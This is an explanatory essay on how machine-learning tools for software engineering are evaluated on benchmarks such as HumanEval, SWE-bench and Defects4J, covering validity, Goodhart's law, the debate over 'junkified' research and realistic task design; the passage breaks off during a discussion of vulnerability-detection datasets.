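# Benchmark-driven evaluation in machine learning for software engineering: unrealistic tasks, junkification and better evaluation design

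## How machine-learning techniques for software engineering are evaluated

Researchers in machine learning for software engineering build systems that do parts of a programmer's work. Most newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. In code generation, the system receives a description ("add one to every number in this list") and writes the function. In program repair, it receives a program with a bug and returns a patch, a set of lines to change. In test generation, it writes tests to catch mistakes in existing code. In vulnerability detection, it predicts whether an attacker could exploit a given function, and in code summarisation, it describes a function in a sentence of plain English.

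Researchers mostly compare machine-learning techniques for software engineering on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed scoring rule. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, counted 273 benchmarks published since 2014, including 71 in 2024. About a third (34.4%) concern code generation, compared with 15.4% for repair and maintenance and 5.4% for vulnerability detection, so the most evidence is available for writing new code.

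An alternative to benchmarks is to give a tool to developers and see whether it helps. In *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM, Google software engineer Satish Chandra calls users' experience the ultimate measure, but notes that it comes late and causes users some inconvenience. Companies therefore run benchmarks first, as a proxy, and test the product with users afterwards. University groups often have no product or users, so a benchmark score may be their only evidence.

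### One paper, from task to claim

Suppose a research group tries to improve program repair by showing a language model three past fixes for similar bugs in the same project before asking it for a patch. Showing the model these fixes is the group's technique. The language model is a separate, ready-made component that the group could replace with another.

The group first needs a task formulation, the exact statement of what the system receives, what it must return and what counts as correct. The group decides that the system will receive a Java project, a failing test that exposes the bug and the name of the faulty method. The system must return a new version of that method, and the patch is correct if all the project's tests pass. The group is already assuming that developers also start with a failing test and know which method is faulty, and that they would be content with any patch that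 passes.

The group collects 400 bugs that developers of open-source Java projects have already fixed. The score will help a developer only if these bugs resemble, in kind and proportion, those the developer encounters. The fixes also should not have been in the language model's training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" for cases where benchmark problems or their solutions appear in that data.

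The metric is the share of the 400 bugs that the system fixes with its first patch. Using this metric assumes that fixed bugs are about equally valuable, and that nothing it leaves out, such as the time a developer spends reading wrong patches, cancels out the benefit.

The group then chooses a baseline, an existing or simpler method to compare with its own. It picks a repair tool from the year before. If a developer would otherwise paste the failing test into an ordinary chat assistant, beating that tool doesn't show that the new method would help them. Both methods also need to run on the same language model with the same budget, or the model may explain the difference in results.

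The results table reads:

| Method | Bugs fixed, of 400 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's tool | 86 | 21.5% |
| New technique | 92 | 23.0% |

The benchmark gain, the technique's score minus the baseline's, is 1.5 percentage points, or six bugs. Language models can give different answers on different runs, so the group is assuming that the gain is not due to chance. Many researchers don't check this assumption. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of every kind and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

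Finally the group writes that its technique is "state of the art", meaning it has the best published score on this benchmark. The score covers only 400 bugs, but readers will take the claim to be about program repair in general. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues describe the same chain across machine learning, from idea to trained model to test score to improvement over earlier methods. They point out that the last link, from a better score to better results on real problems, is usually assumed, because people often build benchmarks purely for research. Transfer is the extent to which a benchmark gain reappears in real software work, and nothing in the invented paper measures it.

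### Five benchmarks

Before 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. One common measure was BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, which counts shared runs of words. But programs with quite different text can do the same thing, and a single wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches the reference. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs often got higher BLEU scores than right ones. They proposed running the code instead, and released HumanEval for this purpose. It has 164 Python problems that they wrote by hand, each with a function signature, a short description and tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

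HumanEval's metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, one generates n programs for the problem, counts the number c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The choice of k therefore matters a great deal. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The larger figure supposes that someone can pick the working program out of the hundred, and a programmer who has no tests to hand cannot easily do that. HumanEval is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the strongest models, since recent ones score close to 100%.

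MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, appeared a month after HumanEval. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, had crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge write 974 small problems, most described in one sentence. The solutions average 6.8 lines. A program counts as correct if it passes three tests, all of which appear in the prompt. Austin and colleagues checked and edited 426 of the problems by hand.

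Defects4J is an older benchmark of real bugs. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) built it because software-testing researchers were mostly planting artificial bugs, since real ones were hard to extract and reproduce. The first version had 357 bugs from five Java programs, and the current version has 854 from 17 projects. Each bug comes with a buggy and a fixed version of the code and at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Scoring depends on the study. Repair researchers usually count the bugs for which the patched program passes the tests, while test-generation researchers count the bugs that their generated tests expose.

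SWE-bench moved the field from single functions to whole projects. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took their problems from GitHub, a site where many developers keep their code. An "issue" on GitHub is a bug report or feature request, and a "pull request" is a proposed change to the code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The system receives the issue text and the full code, on average 438,000 lines, and must return a patch. The score is the percentage of issues for which the patch applies and all the associated tests pass. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

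Some of those problems were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of them, with three developers reviewing each problem, and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a patch must pass two sets of tests, which the system doesn't see. The first set fails before the original fix, so it checks that the patch resolves the issue. The second passes both before and after the fix, so it checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the problems when the benchmark was released. The best score had reached 80.9% by the time OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which announced that the company had stopped reporting the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination.

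Developers of the strongest models have since switched to other benchmarks. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found nine coding benchmarks, with 34 to 1,865 tasks each, in the release reports of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. None of the five benchmarks above is among them, though three of the nine have SWE-bench in their names.

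### What a score measures, and where it holds

Construct validity is how well a score measures the ability that people say it measures. The term comes from psychological testing, where a test has to stand in for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that represents it and the metric that scores the task. For HumanEval, the task is writing short functions from descriptions and the metric is pass@k. These are a good fit for measuring "writing short functions" but a poor fit for "programming ability", because programmers also work out what users want, design systems, review other people's code and maintain old code.

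Berndt and colleagues could analyse eight of their nine benchmarks, and found that only two explicitly stated the ability being measured. Seven of the eight used the share of tasks passed as a metric, under labels as broad as "software engineering capability". They note that this does not prove any of the benchmarks invalid. But with such vague labels, readers often have to guess what a pass rate stands for.

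A benchmark score can also reflect something unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, if all the vulnerable functions in a dataset came from one project and all the safe functions came from another, a model could get a nearly perfect score by recognising the two projects' naming habits, without detecting any vulnerabilities.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the data and setting that produced it. A repair technique that does well on 12 popular Python projects may do badly on the C code in a car's brakes. A result can also fail to hold in a much closer setting. JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* describes a test of models that various groups had trained further to do well on SWE-bench. The JetBrains team gave them self-contained programming problems and three other kinds of task in Django, the web framework that supplies almost half of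 SWE-bench Verified: writing a method, finishing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. Across these tests, the models did worse than their untuned originals more often than they did better.

JetBrains Research treats this as a failure of construct validity because people advertise SWE-bench scores as a measure of coding ability. If they claimed only that the models resolve more GitHub issues, the same result would only show limited external validity, which is much less embarrassing.

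Both differ from what Liao and colleagues call internal validity, which is whether the comparison is sound within the benchmark itself. If the hypothetical group had tuned its own technique for weeks but run the baseline with default settings, the 1.5-point gain would be suspect even for those 400 bugs.

### Unrealistic tasks and simplified ones

Every benchmark leaves something out. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, so calling all the others unrealistic would be useless. A task formulation is unrealistic only if its inputs, mix of cases or definition of success differ from the developer's problem in ways that affect the result. If the differences don't affect the result, the task is merely simplified.

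In SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues measured how the choice of input files affects a model's score. A whole project was too long for the models of 2023 to read, so they used a keyword search to choose which files to show. In a second setting, which they call "less realistic", they showed the models exactly the files that the real fix had changed, which a developer starting on an issue may not know. Claude 2's score rose from 1.96% with the keyword search to 4.8% with these files.

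Supplying the right files also narrowed the gap between models. With keyword search, Claude 2 resolved almost three times as many issues as SWE-Llama 13b, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained themselves (1.96% against 0.70%). With the right files, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and SWE-Llama resolved 91. The gap probably narrowed because SWE-Llama's training examples had also come with the relevant files. A researcher who used only the second setting would have concluded that the two models performed almost equally well.

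The mix of cases in a benchmark can be just as misleading. Suppose a vulnerability detector flags 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On a benchmark of 1,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. In a codebase where 10 functions in 1,000 are vulnerable, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and a developer would probably switch it off. The definition of success can also be wrong. BLEU is a clear example because it scored code by its resemblance to a reference solution, while developers need code that works.

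The tidying that goes into Defects4J, by contrast, looks like simplification. Its maintainers go through each bug-fixing change by hand and remove whatever is unrelated to the bug, such as refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) or a new feature. Real changes are messier, but the bug is still the one the developers had, and it is hard to see why a technique that outperforms others on the tidied version should do worse than them on the untidy one.

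Defects4J, which includes a failing test for every bug, can support a simplified task in one paper and an unrealistic one in another. In a study of test generation, the failing test does no harm as long as the researchers use it only to confirm that the bug is real. But a repair system that receives the test as input has information that a developer working only from a user's complaint lacks, and it may well fix fewer bugs without it. Researchers can tell which kind of task they have by putting back what the formulation removed and checking whether the result changes.

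People who design or judge an evaluation face these questions in roughly the same order as in the invented paper. The task comes first because it determines which data would be suitable. The data come next, followed by the scoring rule and the baseline. Once those are settled, it makes sense to ask whether a gain is larger than the noise and where the technique fails, and then whether the gain shows up in real software. All of this takes time, and people disagree about how often researchers take that time while the number of AI papers is growing so fast.

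## Whether benchmark-driven research is turning into junk

Junkification means growth in the volume of research while its value as knowledge falls. The term comes from studies of publishing. *The Junkification of Research* (Rhodes and Linnenluecke, 2025) applies it to academic journals and does not discuss software engineering or benchmarks. Software engineering researchers who worry about benchmark-driven work have a similar concern but mostly use other terms. There is good evidence that their field publishes far more papers than it did a few years ago, but the evidence that those papers are worth less is much weaker and mostly testimony.

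### From online marketplaces to journals

In January 2023, a New York Magazine article on the "junkification" of Amazon described how the company had let in large numbers of outside sellers with little regard for quality, so that shoppers had to pick through rows of near-identical goods. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this kind of decline "enshittification". In his account, a platform starts out useful, so people join. Once they depend on it, the owner can earn more by selling the best places in the search results, and the results get worse. People stay anyway because they would lose their contacts or purchases if they left.

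Rhodes and Linnenluecke argue that academic publishing has gone the same way. In a short version of their essay on the website of UTS, the University of Technology Sydney, where both are professors, they list five stages:

1. Research becomes a commodity. Universities judge their staff by journal rankings and citation scores, so a paper's worth to its author depends more on where it appears than on what is in it.
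2. Pay-to-publish journals multiply. The top journals have few places, so authors look elsewhere. Open-access journals began as a way to let everyone read research for free, but many charge authors instead (up to €9,500 per paper at *Nature*). A publisher that collects a fee for each accepted paper earns more by accepting more papers.
3. Quality control weakens. Publishers add special issues so quickly that peer review may suffer. In 2023 the citation database Web of Science removed about 50 journals.
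4. Low-quality papers pile up, and readers struggle to find the authoritative work on a topic.
5. Quantity overwhelms the system, which no longer does much to advance knowledge.

Academics stay with journals for much the same reason that users stay on Facebook. A researcher who put papers only in a university's online archive would lose the credit that comes with journal publication.

Major databases indexed 1.92 million papers in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, a rise of 47%. Rhodes and Linnenluecke's evidence for a fall in quality is more scattered and includes the removed journals and estimates of how many journals take fees without reviewing anything. They call for more research on how far the problem extends, and they restrict the term "junkification" to the parts of publishing where income depends directly on volume.

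That restriction matters for software engineering because the papers its critics object to mostly appear at selective conferences, where authors are more likely to complain about harsh reviewers than about a lack of them. The first stage applies well, since software engineering academics also need papers in the right places, but the second and third fit less well.

Groome, Yong and Li (2026), in *Research "junkification" is caused by researchers, not journals*, agree that there is too much low-value research but think Rhodes and Linnenluecke have the cause backwards. In their account, public money trains and employs more academics than are needed. Graduate programmes in psychology, they say, have also dropped standardised tests in favour of recommendation letters and personal statements, which predict research performance less well. This larger, less strictly selected group of researchers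 writes more manuscripts, and new journals are started to publish them. Rankings and citation counts are then used to sort more work than anyone can read. These measures favour safe papers, because panels with hundreds of applications to review take few risks.

Groome and colleagues cite research that links test scores to later productivity and citations, but none that ties the change in admissions to worse papers. They concede that many of their claims are "only theoretical". They also conclude that their own framework, evolutionary psychology, resists junkification better than most fields, a self-favoring conclusion that deserves some caution. Moving to non-profit journals would reduce the amount of junk if Rhodes and Linnenluecke are right, but if Groome and colleagues are right, the same papers would turn up there. Both mechanisms could be at work, and neither side has data that would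 distinguish them.

*The sterile society* (2026) uses "research junkification" more loosely, to mean large volumes of safe, very similar papers that researchers write because institutions reward output they can count. This can happen even when nobody pays a fee or skips peer review, so this sense is closer to the complaint in software engineering.

### The complaint in software engineering

Mockus, Rigby and Abreu argue in *The Software Engineering Research Paradox* (2026) that research on problems such as defect prediction (guessing which parts of a program contain bugs) began with real difficulties but has turned into "puzzle-solving", meaning work on minor, solvable variations of a large problem, using whatever data are convenient. They use the phrase as an insult, unlike the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who originally used it to describe scientists' everyday work within an accepted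 framework.

Mockus and colleagues say that slightly better approximate solutions pile up until the volume hides the important ones. Researchers test their tools on small open-source projects and make assumptions that fail inside companies. Reviewers ask for data that companies cannot release, which excludes many studies done under realistic conditions. If nothing changes, Mockus and colleagues expect an "irrelevance cascade" in which the conferences stay busy and competitive, but developers consult them less and less, and the important ideas appear elsewhere. Within about ten years, the conferences would mainly train academics and give them credentials.

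Mockus and colleagues cite as evidence three innovations that did not first appear at a software engineering conference or in a journal: React, which Facebook released in 2013 for building web interfaces, Google's methods for keeping large services running, and GitHub's pull requests. But they picked these successes with hindsight, and they do not count the industrial ideas that failed or the academic ones that companies adopted. The three are also weak evidence about benchmarks in particular, because a benchmark paper would not have produced any of them. SWE-bench is a partial counterexample, because university researchers built it and the largest AI companies used it for years. But its creators presented it at a machine-learning conference, and Mockus and colleagues complain about this kind of migration.

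Menzies, Avgeriou and colleagues (2026), in *SE Journals in 2036*, blame benchmarks more directly. They edit software engineering journals, and they write as if looking back from 2036, so the reforms they describe are fiction, but their diagnosis is of the present. They think a benchmark can be a catalyst or a cage, and that careless use takes it through four stages:

- **Rejected:** researchers say that nobody will ever find the data.
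- **Respected:** they admit that it sometimes helps.
- **Expected:** reviewers tell authors that they must compare their work with a particular baseline.
- **Exhausted:** papers report that a tool is better by some percentage, and few people ask whether the dataset still represents anything.

Menzies and colleagues call the last stage a graveyard and say that several subfields had reached it by the mid-2020s, but they don't name the subfields or give figures. Exhaustion in their sense doesn't require scores near the maximum, like those on HumanEval. A benchmark on which the best tool scores 23% could also be exhausted if the last few points gained came from learning its peculiarities.

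The community survey for the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE 2026) drew 280 responses, mainly from tenured European academics with more than 11 years of experience, according to *How Software Engineering Research Overlooks Local Industry* (2026). *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci and Mbaka, 2026) reprints many of the answers. One respondent wrote that practitioners do not care about "We improved x% over a random and toy baseline". Another said that much work on machine learning for code overfits small or outdated datasets such as Defects4J. A third blamed the demand for novelty for low-impact "AI for X" papers.

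Other respondents disagreed. One wanted reviewers to accept code from programming contests instead of insisting on messy open-source projects. Another thought software engineering was too picky about what counts as an improvement, and pointed to machine learning, where researchers compete to improve on one another's work. Someone else blamed the emphasis on rigour and big samples for distancing research from practitioners. Massacci and Mbaka chose the answers by searching for words such as "novel" and "rigor", so their collection does not show how common any of these views is.

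Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, sorted the survey answers by theme. When asked what does not work in the community, 26.2% of those who answered wrote mainly about peer review and publication, 24.9% about the research agenda and its relevance, and only 6.4% about AI. AI came up more in answers about fears for the next generation, 20.2% of which were mainly about changes that AI would bring. Rahman and Shah (2026), in *Be a Partner, not a Bystander in Software Engineering Practice*, also conclude from the survey that the community is deeply concerned about its relevance to industry.

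These shares are rough because the respondents chose to take part and a language model sorted their answers. Saghi and colleagues warn against reading the results as estimates for the whole field, and none of the questions they used was about benchmarks. The answers also do not amount to a call for less AI research. *Moving Forward with Generative AI in Software Engineering Research* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers wanted clearer norms and evaluation standards specific to software engineering, rather than restrictions.

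### How sensible choices could add up

Mockus and colleagues say they are not criticising individuals. In their account, authors, reviewers and institutions each make small, rational choices that together cause the damage. The invented program repair group shows how this could happen.

A doctoral student in the group has three years and needs publications. She could spend the first year persuading a company to share its bugs and then find that she isn't allowed to publish the data. Instead, she downloads a benchmark, which she can do in an afternoon.

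Reviewers are short of time. Menzies and colleagues report that one journal, *TOSEM*, handled about 2,000 submissions in 2025, counting revisions, and that editors may have to send up to 20 invitations to find reviewers for a paper. A reviewer can check in a few minutes that a paper uses a well-known benchmark and that its new technique has the highest score. Judging whether developers would want the tool takes longer, and other reviewers can easily dispute the answer. A paper with a good results table is therefore safer to submit.

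The next student sees which papers were accepted, so he uses the same benchmark and has to beat 23.0%. He tries 20 variants of his idea and reports only the best one. A colleague has an idea that would save developers time without fixing more bugs. She would have no benchmark improvement to report, so she works on something else.

In *Dear researchers* (2026), Henley describes similar pressure on researchers' choice of topic. Funders ask for AI proposals, conferences add AI to their lists of topics, universities advertise AI posts, and Henley's AI papers attract far more citations than the rest. Henley thinks researchers neglect the reliability of cloud services as a result, and mentions an Amazon outage in October 2025 that cost businesses an estimated $581 million or more in 15 hours.

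Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual explanation for what happens to the scores. In its common form, it holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A little algebra shows one way this can happen. Let s be a technique's score advantage over its average competitor. Split it into a, the part that would also appear on other bugs, and b, the part that exists only on this benchmark, through luck or the quirks of its projects. Then s = a + b. If a and b vary independently among the techniques that people try, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the average real advantage of techniques with score advantage s is

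s × Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(b)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose b has a standard deviation of 2 points. When the benchmark is new, techniques differ a lot and a has a standard deviation of 5 points, so on average 25/29 of a score advantage, or 86%, is real. Some years later, everyone has adopted the big improvements and a has a standard deviation of only 1 point, so on average only 1/5 is real. The expected real advantage of a technique that leads by 3 points therefore falls from 2.6 points to 0.6. This can happen without researchers becoming less honest or less careful, though deliberate tuning to the benchmark would make it worse.

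The numbers are invented, and for a real benchmark someone would have to measure both spreads. The evidence for the rest of the chain is uneven. The journals' own figures show the overload, but the evidence that reviewers prefer a tidy table to a useful tool is mostly what researchers report about one another.

### The case for benchmarks

Without shared benchmarks, each research group would pick its own examples, naturally choosing ones on which its technique did well. Sim, Easterbrook and Holt (2003) wanted software engineering to use more benchmarks for this sort of reason. They had noticed that rapid technical progress and a stronger community often follow when a research area adopts a benchmark, and they challenged their field to become "more scientific and cohesive" by defining benchmarks together.

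In *Benchmarking*, a set of slides on the theory, Sim attributes most of the benefit to the process of building a benchmark rather than to the finished test. Researchers have to agree on which comparison matters, which problems represent the field and what counts as doing well. They also have to state unspoken assumptions, and the discussions tend to be emotional. A test becomes a standard only when the community accepts it, so one that a laboratory designs for itself doesn't count. Sim and colleagues had gone through this process with researchers in reverse engineering, who work out a program's design from its code.

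Benchmarks also help good ideas spread. Sim quotes Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition, who recalled that once competing groups used common databases, successful ideas appeared in other systems within a few months. Each new system then helped to confirm or refute the idea, so an approach that works only for its inventors will not be widely adopted.

Sim also draws on Kuhn but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Mockus and colleagues. In Sim's theory, a benchmark turns a field's shared framework into a concrete guide to action, and steady work within that framework is how science normally advances. Mockus and colleagues think the puzzles no longer represent the practical problems they once stood for. Both could be right about different benchmarks, since solving puzzles is worthwhile as long as they still resemble the practical problems.

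Sim's theory comes from a study of successful benchmarks, so it cannot show how often benchmarks fail. Sim lists overfitting, committing too early and closing off other directions among the dangers, though the last is supposed to be temporary.

Pugh (2001) argued that rigorous experiments on how people design software are difficult, expensive and rare, and that requiring them before publication would constrict the field. Benchmarks let a small university group test an idea that it could not afford to try on a hundred developers, and anyone can repeat the test. In *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research* (2021), Hasselbring regards this built-in replication as a main strength of the method. Hasselbring also noted that the field's published standards for empirical research had no checklist for benchmarking, and set out requirements that could form one.

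Even the survey complaint about toy baselines partly supports the defenders. Authors can get away with a weak comparison when readers have no better one available, but on a shared benchmark with published scores, readers can look up what stronger methods achieved.

The best answer to Goodhart's law comes from outside software engineering. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts all the usual charges against benchmarks, including gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, but points out that benchmarks worked anyway. Statisticians would have kept the test data secret, but machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed over them for years, and the field made enormous progress.

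Hardt's explanation is that rankings hold up much better than scores. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a far larger image benchmark. The ImageNet order also carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web data to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy scores do not carry over, even between similar datasets.

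If a new dataset lowers every technique's score by about ten points, the order stays the same. A reader of the invented repair paper would then be wrong to expect the tool to fix 23.0% of a company's bugs, but could still be right to prefer it to last year's tool.

Hardt thinks this stability is weaker for language models. Nobody outside the companies that build them knows exactly what the models trained on, so one model may beat another because it has seen more material like the test. He compares such a model to a worse student who has crammed for the exam. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before testing it.

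He also sees a problem with benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose models A and B compete on three tasks, and the better average rank wins. A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, so it beats B by an average rank of 1.33 to 1.67. Now add two weak models that trail both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2.0. B's ranks are still 2, 2 and 1, so B now wins, although neither model has changed.

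The evidence on rankings in software engineering is mixed. Claude 2 still led SWE-Llama on SWE-bench, but only narrowly, when both received the right files. In the JetBrains test, however, models tuned for SWE-bench often did worse on other tasks than the original, untuned models.

The ImageNet results also come from comparing whole model designs trained on the same data, so they give little reason to trust a six-bug lead between two techniques that run on the same language model. The defence is therefore strongest for large differences between methods with equal access to data, while the critics complain mostly about small differences.

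### What the conferences publish

Saghi and colleagues also took a census of research papers at three leading conferences, ICSE, FSE and ASE. It covered 4,790 papers from 2018 to 2026, except those from ASE 2026, which were not yet available. AI was a central method or subject in 50 of 382 papers in 2018 (13.1%) and in 421 of 769 in 2025 (54.7%).

The conferences published an average of 449 papers a year from 2018 to 2022 and 671 a year from 2023 to 2025. AI papers made up 93.1% of the increase. The number of non-AI papers also grew slightly overall, so AI papers mostly added to other work rather than replacing it. FSE was an exception, with 31 more AI papers and 38 fewer non-AI papers a year.

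Saghi and colleagues then compared the problem in each AI paper from 2023 onwards with the problems researchers had worked on in the previous five years. Of these 1,318 papers, 92.6% dealt with an established problem, such as program repair or test generation. Only 90 posed a new one, and more than half of those were about making language models safe and reliable. At most one posed a new problem that would exist without language models.

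They also sorted all 1,939 AI papers by the main thing each paper does with AI. Overall, 75.5% apply it to a software engineering task and 20.2% evaluate it or support its use. The other 4.3% question the assumptions behind the current approach or develop alternatives to it. The shares changed somewhat between the two periods:

| Main contribution | 2018–2022 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies AI to a task | 82.1% | 72.4% |
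| Evaluates AI or supports its use | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Questions the approach or develops alternatives | 3.5% | 4.7% |

A language model did this coding, mainly from titles and abstracts, using a codebook the researchers had fixed in advance. To check it, two people independently coded 100 papers, of which 88 were usable. The model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. On the type of contribution, the two people agreed for 86.4% of papers, and the model agreed with them for 83.0% to 86.4%. On which of 22 problems a paper addressed, the two people agreed for 65.9%, and the model agreed with them for 67.0% to 81.8%.

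Raw agreement can mislead when most papers fall into one category, so Saghi and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two people reached a kappa of 0.68 on the type of contribution, which implies chance agreement of about 57% and means they achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. In a separate check on 350 papers, agreement between the model and human coders was 0.72.

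Nobody double-coded the split between established and new problems, so the 92.6% is less reliable than the other results. The categories are also broad, which probably makes it easy for a problem to look established. For example, papers on repairing one-line bugs and papers on repairing whole projects both count as program repair. The 4.3% is based on 84 papers, so it is also sensitive to small errors. If 2% of the remaining 1,855 AI papers belonged in that group, its share would rise to 6.2%, which is still small.

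None of this shows that the papers are junk, and Saghi and colleagues warn that their categories do not measure quality. The papers that apply AI range from thin wrappers around a language model to substantial techniques that draw on deep knowledge of how programs behave. Another paper on an established problem can be worthwhile, since developers still have bugs to fix. The share of papers that evaluate AI or support its use has also grown, which suggests that the field has not lost interest in checking its results.

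Junkification requires both a rise in volume and a fall in value, and the census measures only volume. Abstracts rarely show whether the data were realistic, the baseline was strong or the gain was larger than the noise. To tell whether value has fallen, someone would have to read a sample of old and new papers in full and judge each evaluation, starting with whether any developer faces the paper's task.

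## Choosing a task that developers actually have

The invented repair group gave its system a failing test and the name of the faulty method. If developers with a bug usually have neither, a higher score may not help them, however carefully the group runs its experiment. In *Adversarial Benchmarking*, the text of a 2026 keynote, Böhme treats an invalid problem statement as a separate fault from overfitting or a poor metric. He argues that even a faithful metric is useless if the problem itself is invalid.

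### Five questions about a task

Researchers can test a task formulation before they collect any data, by answering five questions about the work they want to help with.

1. Who needs the answer? For program repair, it might be a developer who has just seen a test fail, or a maintainer with a complaint from a user. These are different tasks.
2. What information does that person have at that moment? The system shouldn't receive more than this. It also shouldn't receive much less, since a developer can open any file in the project.
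3. How common is each kind of case? A benchmark made up mostly of one-line bugs says little about a project whose bugs mostly span several files.
4. What does the person do with the output? Someone who reads every patch before accepting it can tolerate some wrong ones. Someone who runs the tool overnight on a thousand bugs can't.
5. What do they use now? If the editor already does the job with one click, a model that also does it adds nothing.

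How developers use the output also limits the acceptable time and cost of producing it, and researchers easily leave these limits out. *ML4SE Research between academia and industry*, a talk by Bogomolov, a research lead at the toolmaker JetBrains, gives some examples. One model completes code better but runs 100 times slower. A refactoring tool can find where to move a method, but it needs a language-model call for every file in the project. A test generator produces excellent tests, but only after running the entire test suite thousands of times.

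Researchers can answer most of these questions by counting cases in project histories and by asking developers, though they seem to ask developers less often. *Practitioners' Expectations on Code Completion* (2023) compared a large survey of developers with the research literature and reported that no earlier study had investigated what developers expect from completion tools, although completion is one of the oldest tasks in the field.

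Bellur, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring*, did both for renaming. A developer who renames `CustomerAccount` to `ClientAccount` probably also wants `processCustomerProfile` to become `processClientProfile`. They examined 609,000 commits (saved changes) in 100 Java projects and found that 57% of renaming was coordinated in this way. They also checked for new commits every hour and wrote to 205 developers who had just made more than five such renames. The 30 who replied said the job had taken them 34 minutes on average. The response rate was low, and developers who found the job tedious may have been more likely to reply, so the average could be too high.

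Bellur and colleagues based the task on what they had learned. The system receives the developer's first rename and the whole project, then suggests further renames. The developer accepts or rejects each one, and the system narrows its search after a rejection. When the researchers removed the developer's feedback, precision (the share of suggestions that were right) fell to about a quarter, so a benchmark without that feedback would have measured a quite different task.

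They also compared the new system with existing tools. An editor's rename command handles one name at a time. One real change to Apache Flink, a data-processing system, involved 24 names. An earlier research tool found 2 of them, the coding agent Claude Code renamed 6 using a model that newer ones have since overtaken, and the new system got 19. These are alternatives a developer might really have tried, though one example can't settle which tool is best.

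### Judging a function without its program

Vulnerability detection is the best-documented case of a task that fails these questions. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, searched twelve leading software engineering and security venues for papers that used machine learning to detect vulnerabilities. From more than 2,500 candidates published between 2020 and 2024, they kept 81. In 71 of these (88%), the task was to decide whether a single function, seen on its own, contained a vulnerability. The share was 95% in 2024. Of the 81 papers, 53 used at least one of the same three datasets, BigVul, Devign and ReVeal.

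Risse and colleagues, who are security researchers, say that when they judge whether a function is vulnerable, they often first want to know how the rest of the program calls it. One of their examples is a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, that splits data into `num_splits` equal parts. If `num_splits` is zero, the function divides by zero and crashes. But there is no vulnerability if all the callers check for zero first.

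So the same function can be vulnerable in one program and safe in another. A classifier that sees only the function has to give the same answer both times, and one of the answers will be wrong. More generally, suppose that a function with text x is vulnerable in a share q(x) of the programs where it might appear. The best accuracy that any classifier can reach on that function is

max(q(x), 1 − q(x)).

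If q(x) is 0.3, the best classifier always answers "safe", so it is right 70% of the time and misses every vulnerability. A bigger model or more training data can't change this, because the input lacks the necessary information.

Risse and colleagues measured how often this matters. They drew 100 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, a newer dataset. They couldn't use ReVeal because its creators had not published the details needed to trace each function to its patch. Two of them independently read each function's patch and any public report of the vulnerability, and spent more than 150 hours on the work. They first decided whether the function really was the source of a vulnerability, and agreed on 82% of the 300. Only 151 were. The other 149 labels were wrong, which is a problem with the choice of data. For the 151, they asked whether someone could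 identify the vulnerability from the function's code alone. They agreed on 98% of these judgements and discussed the rest.

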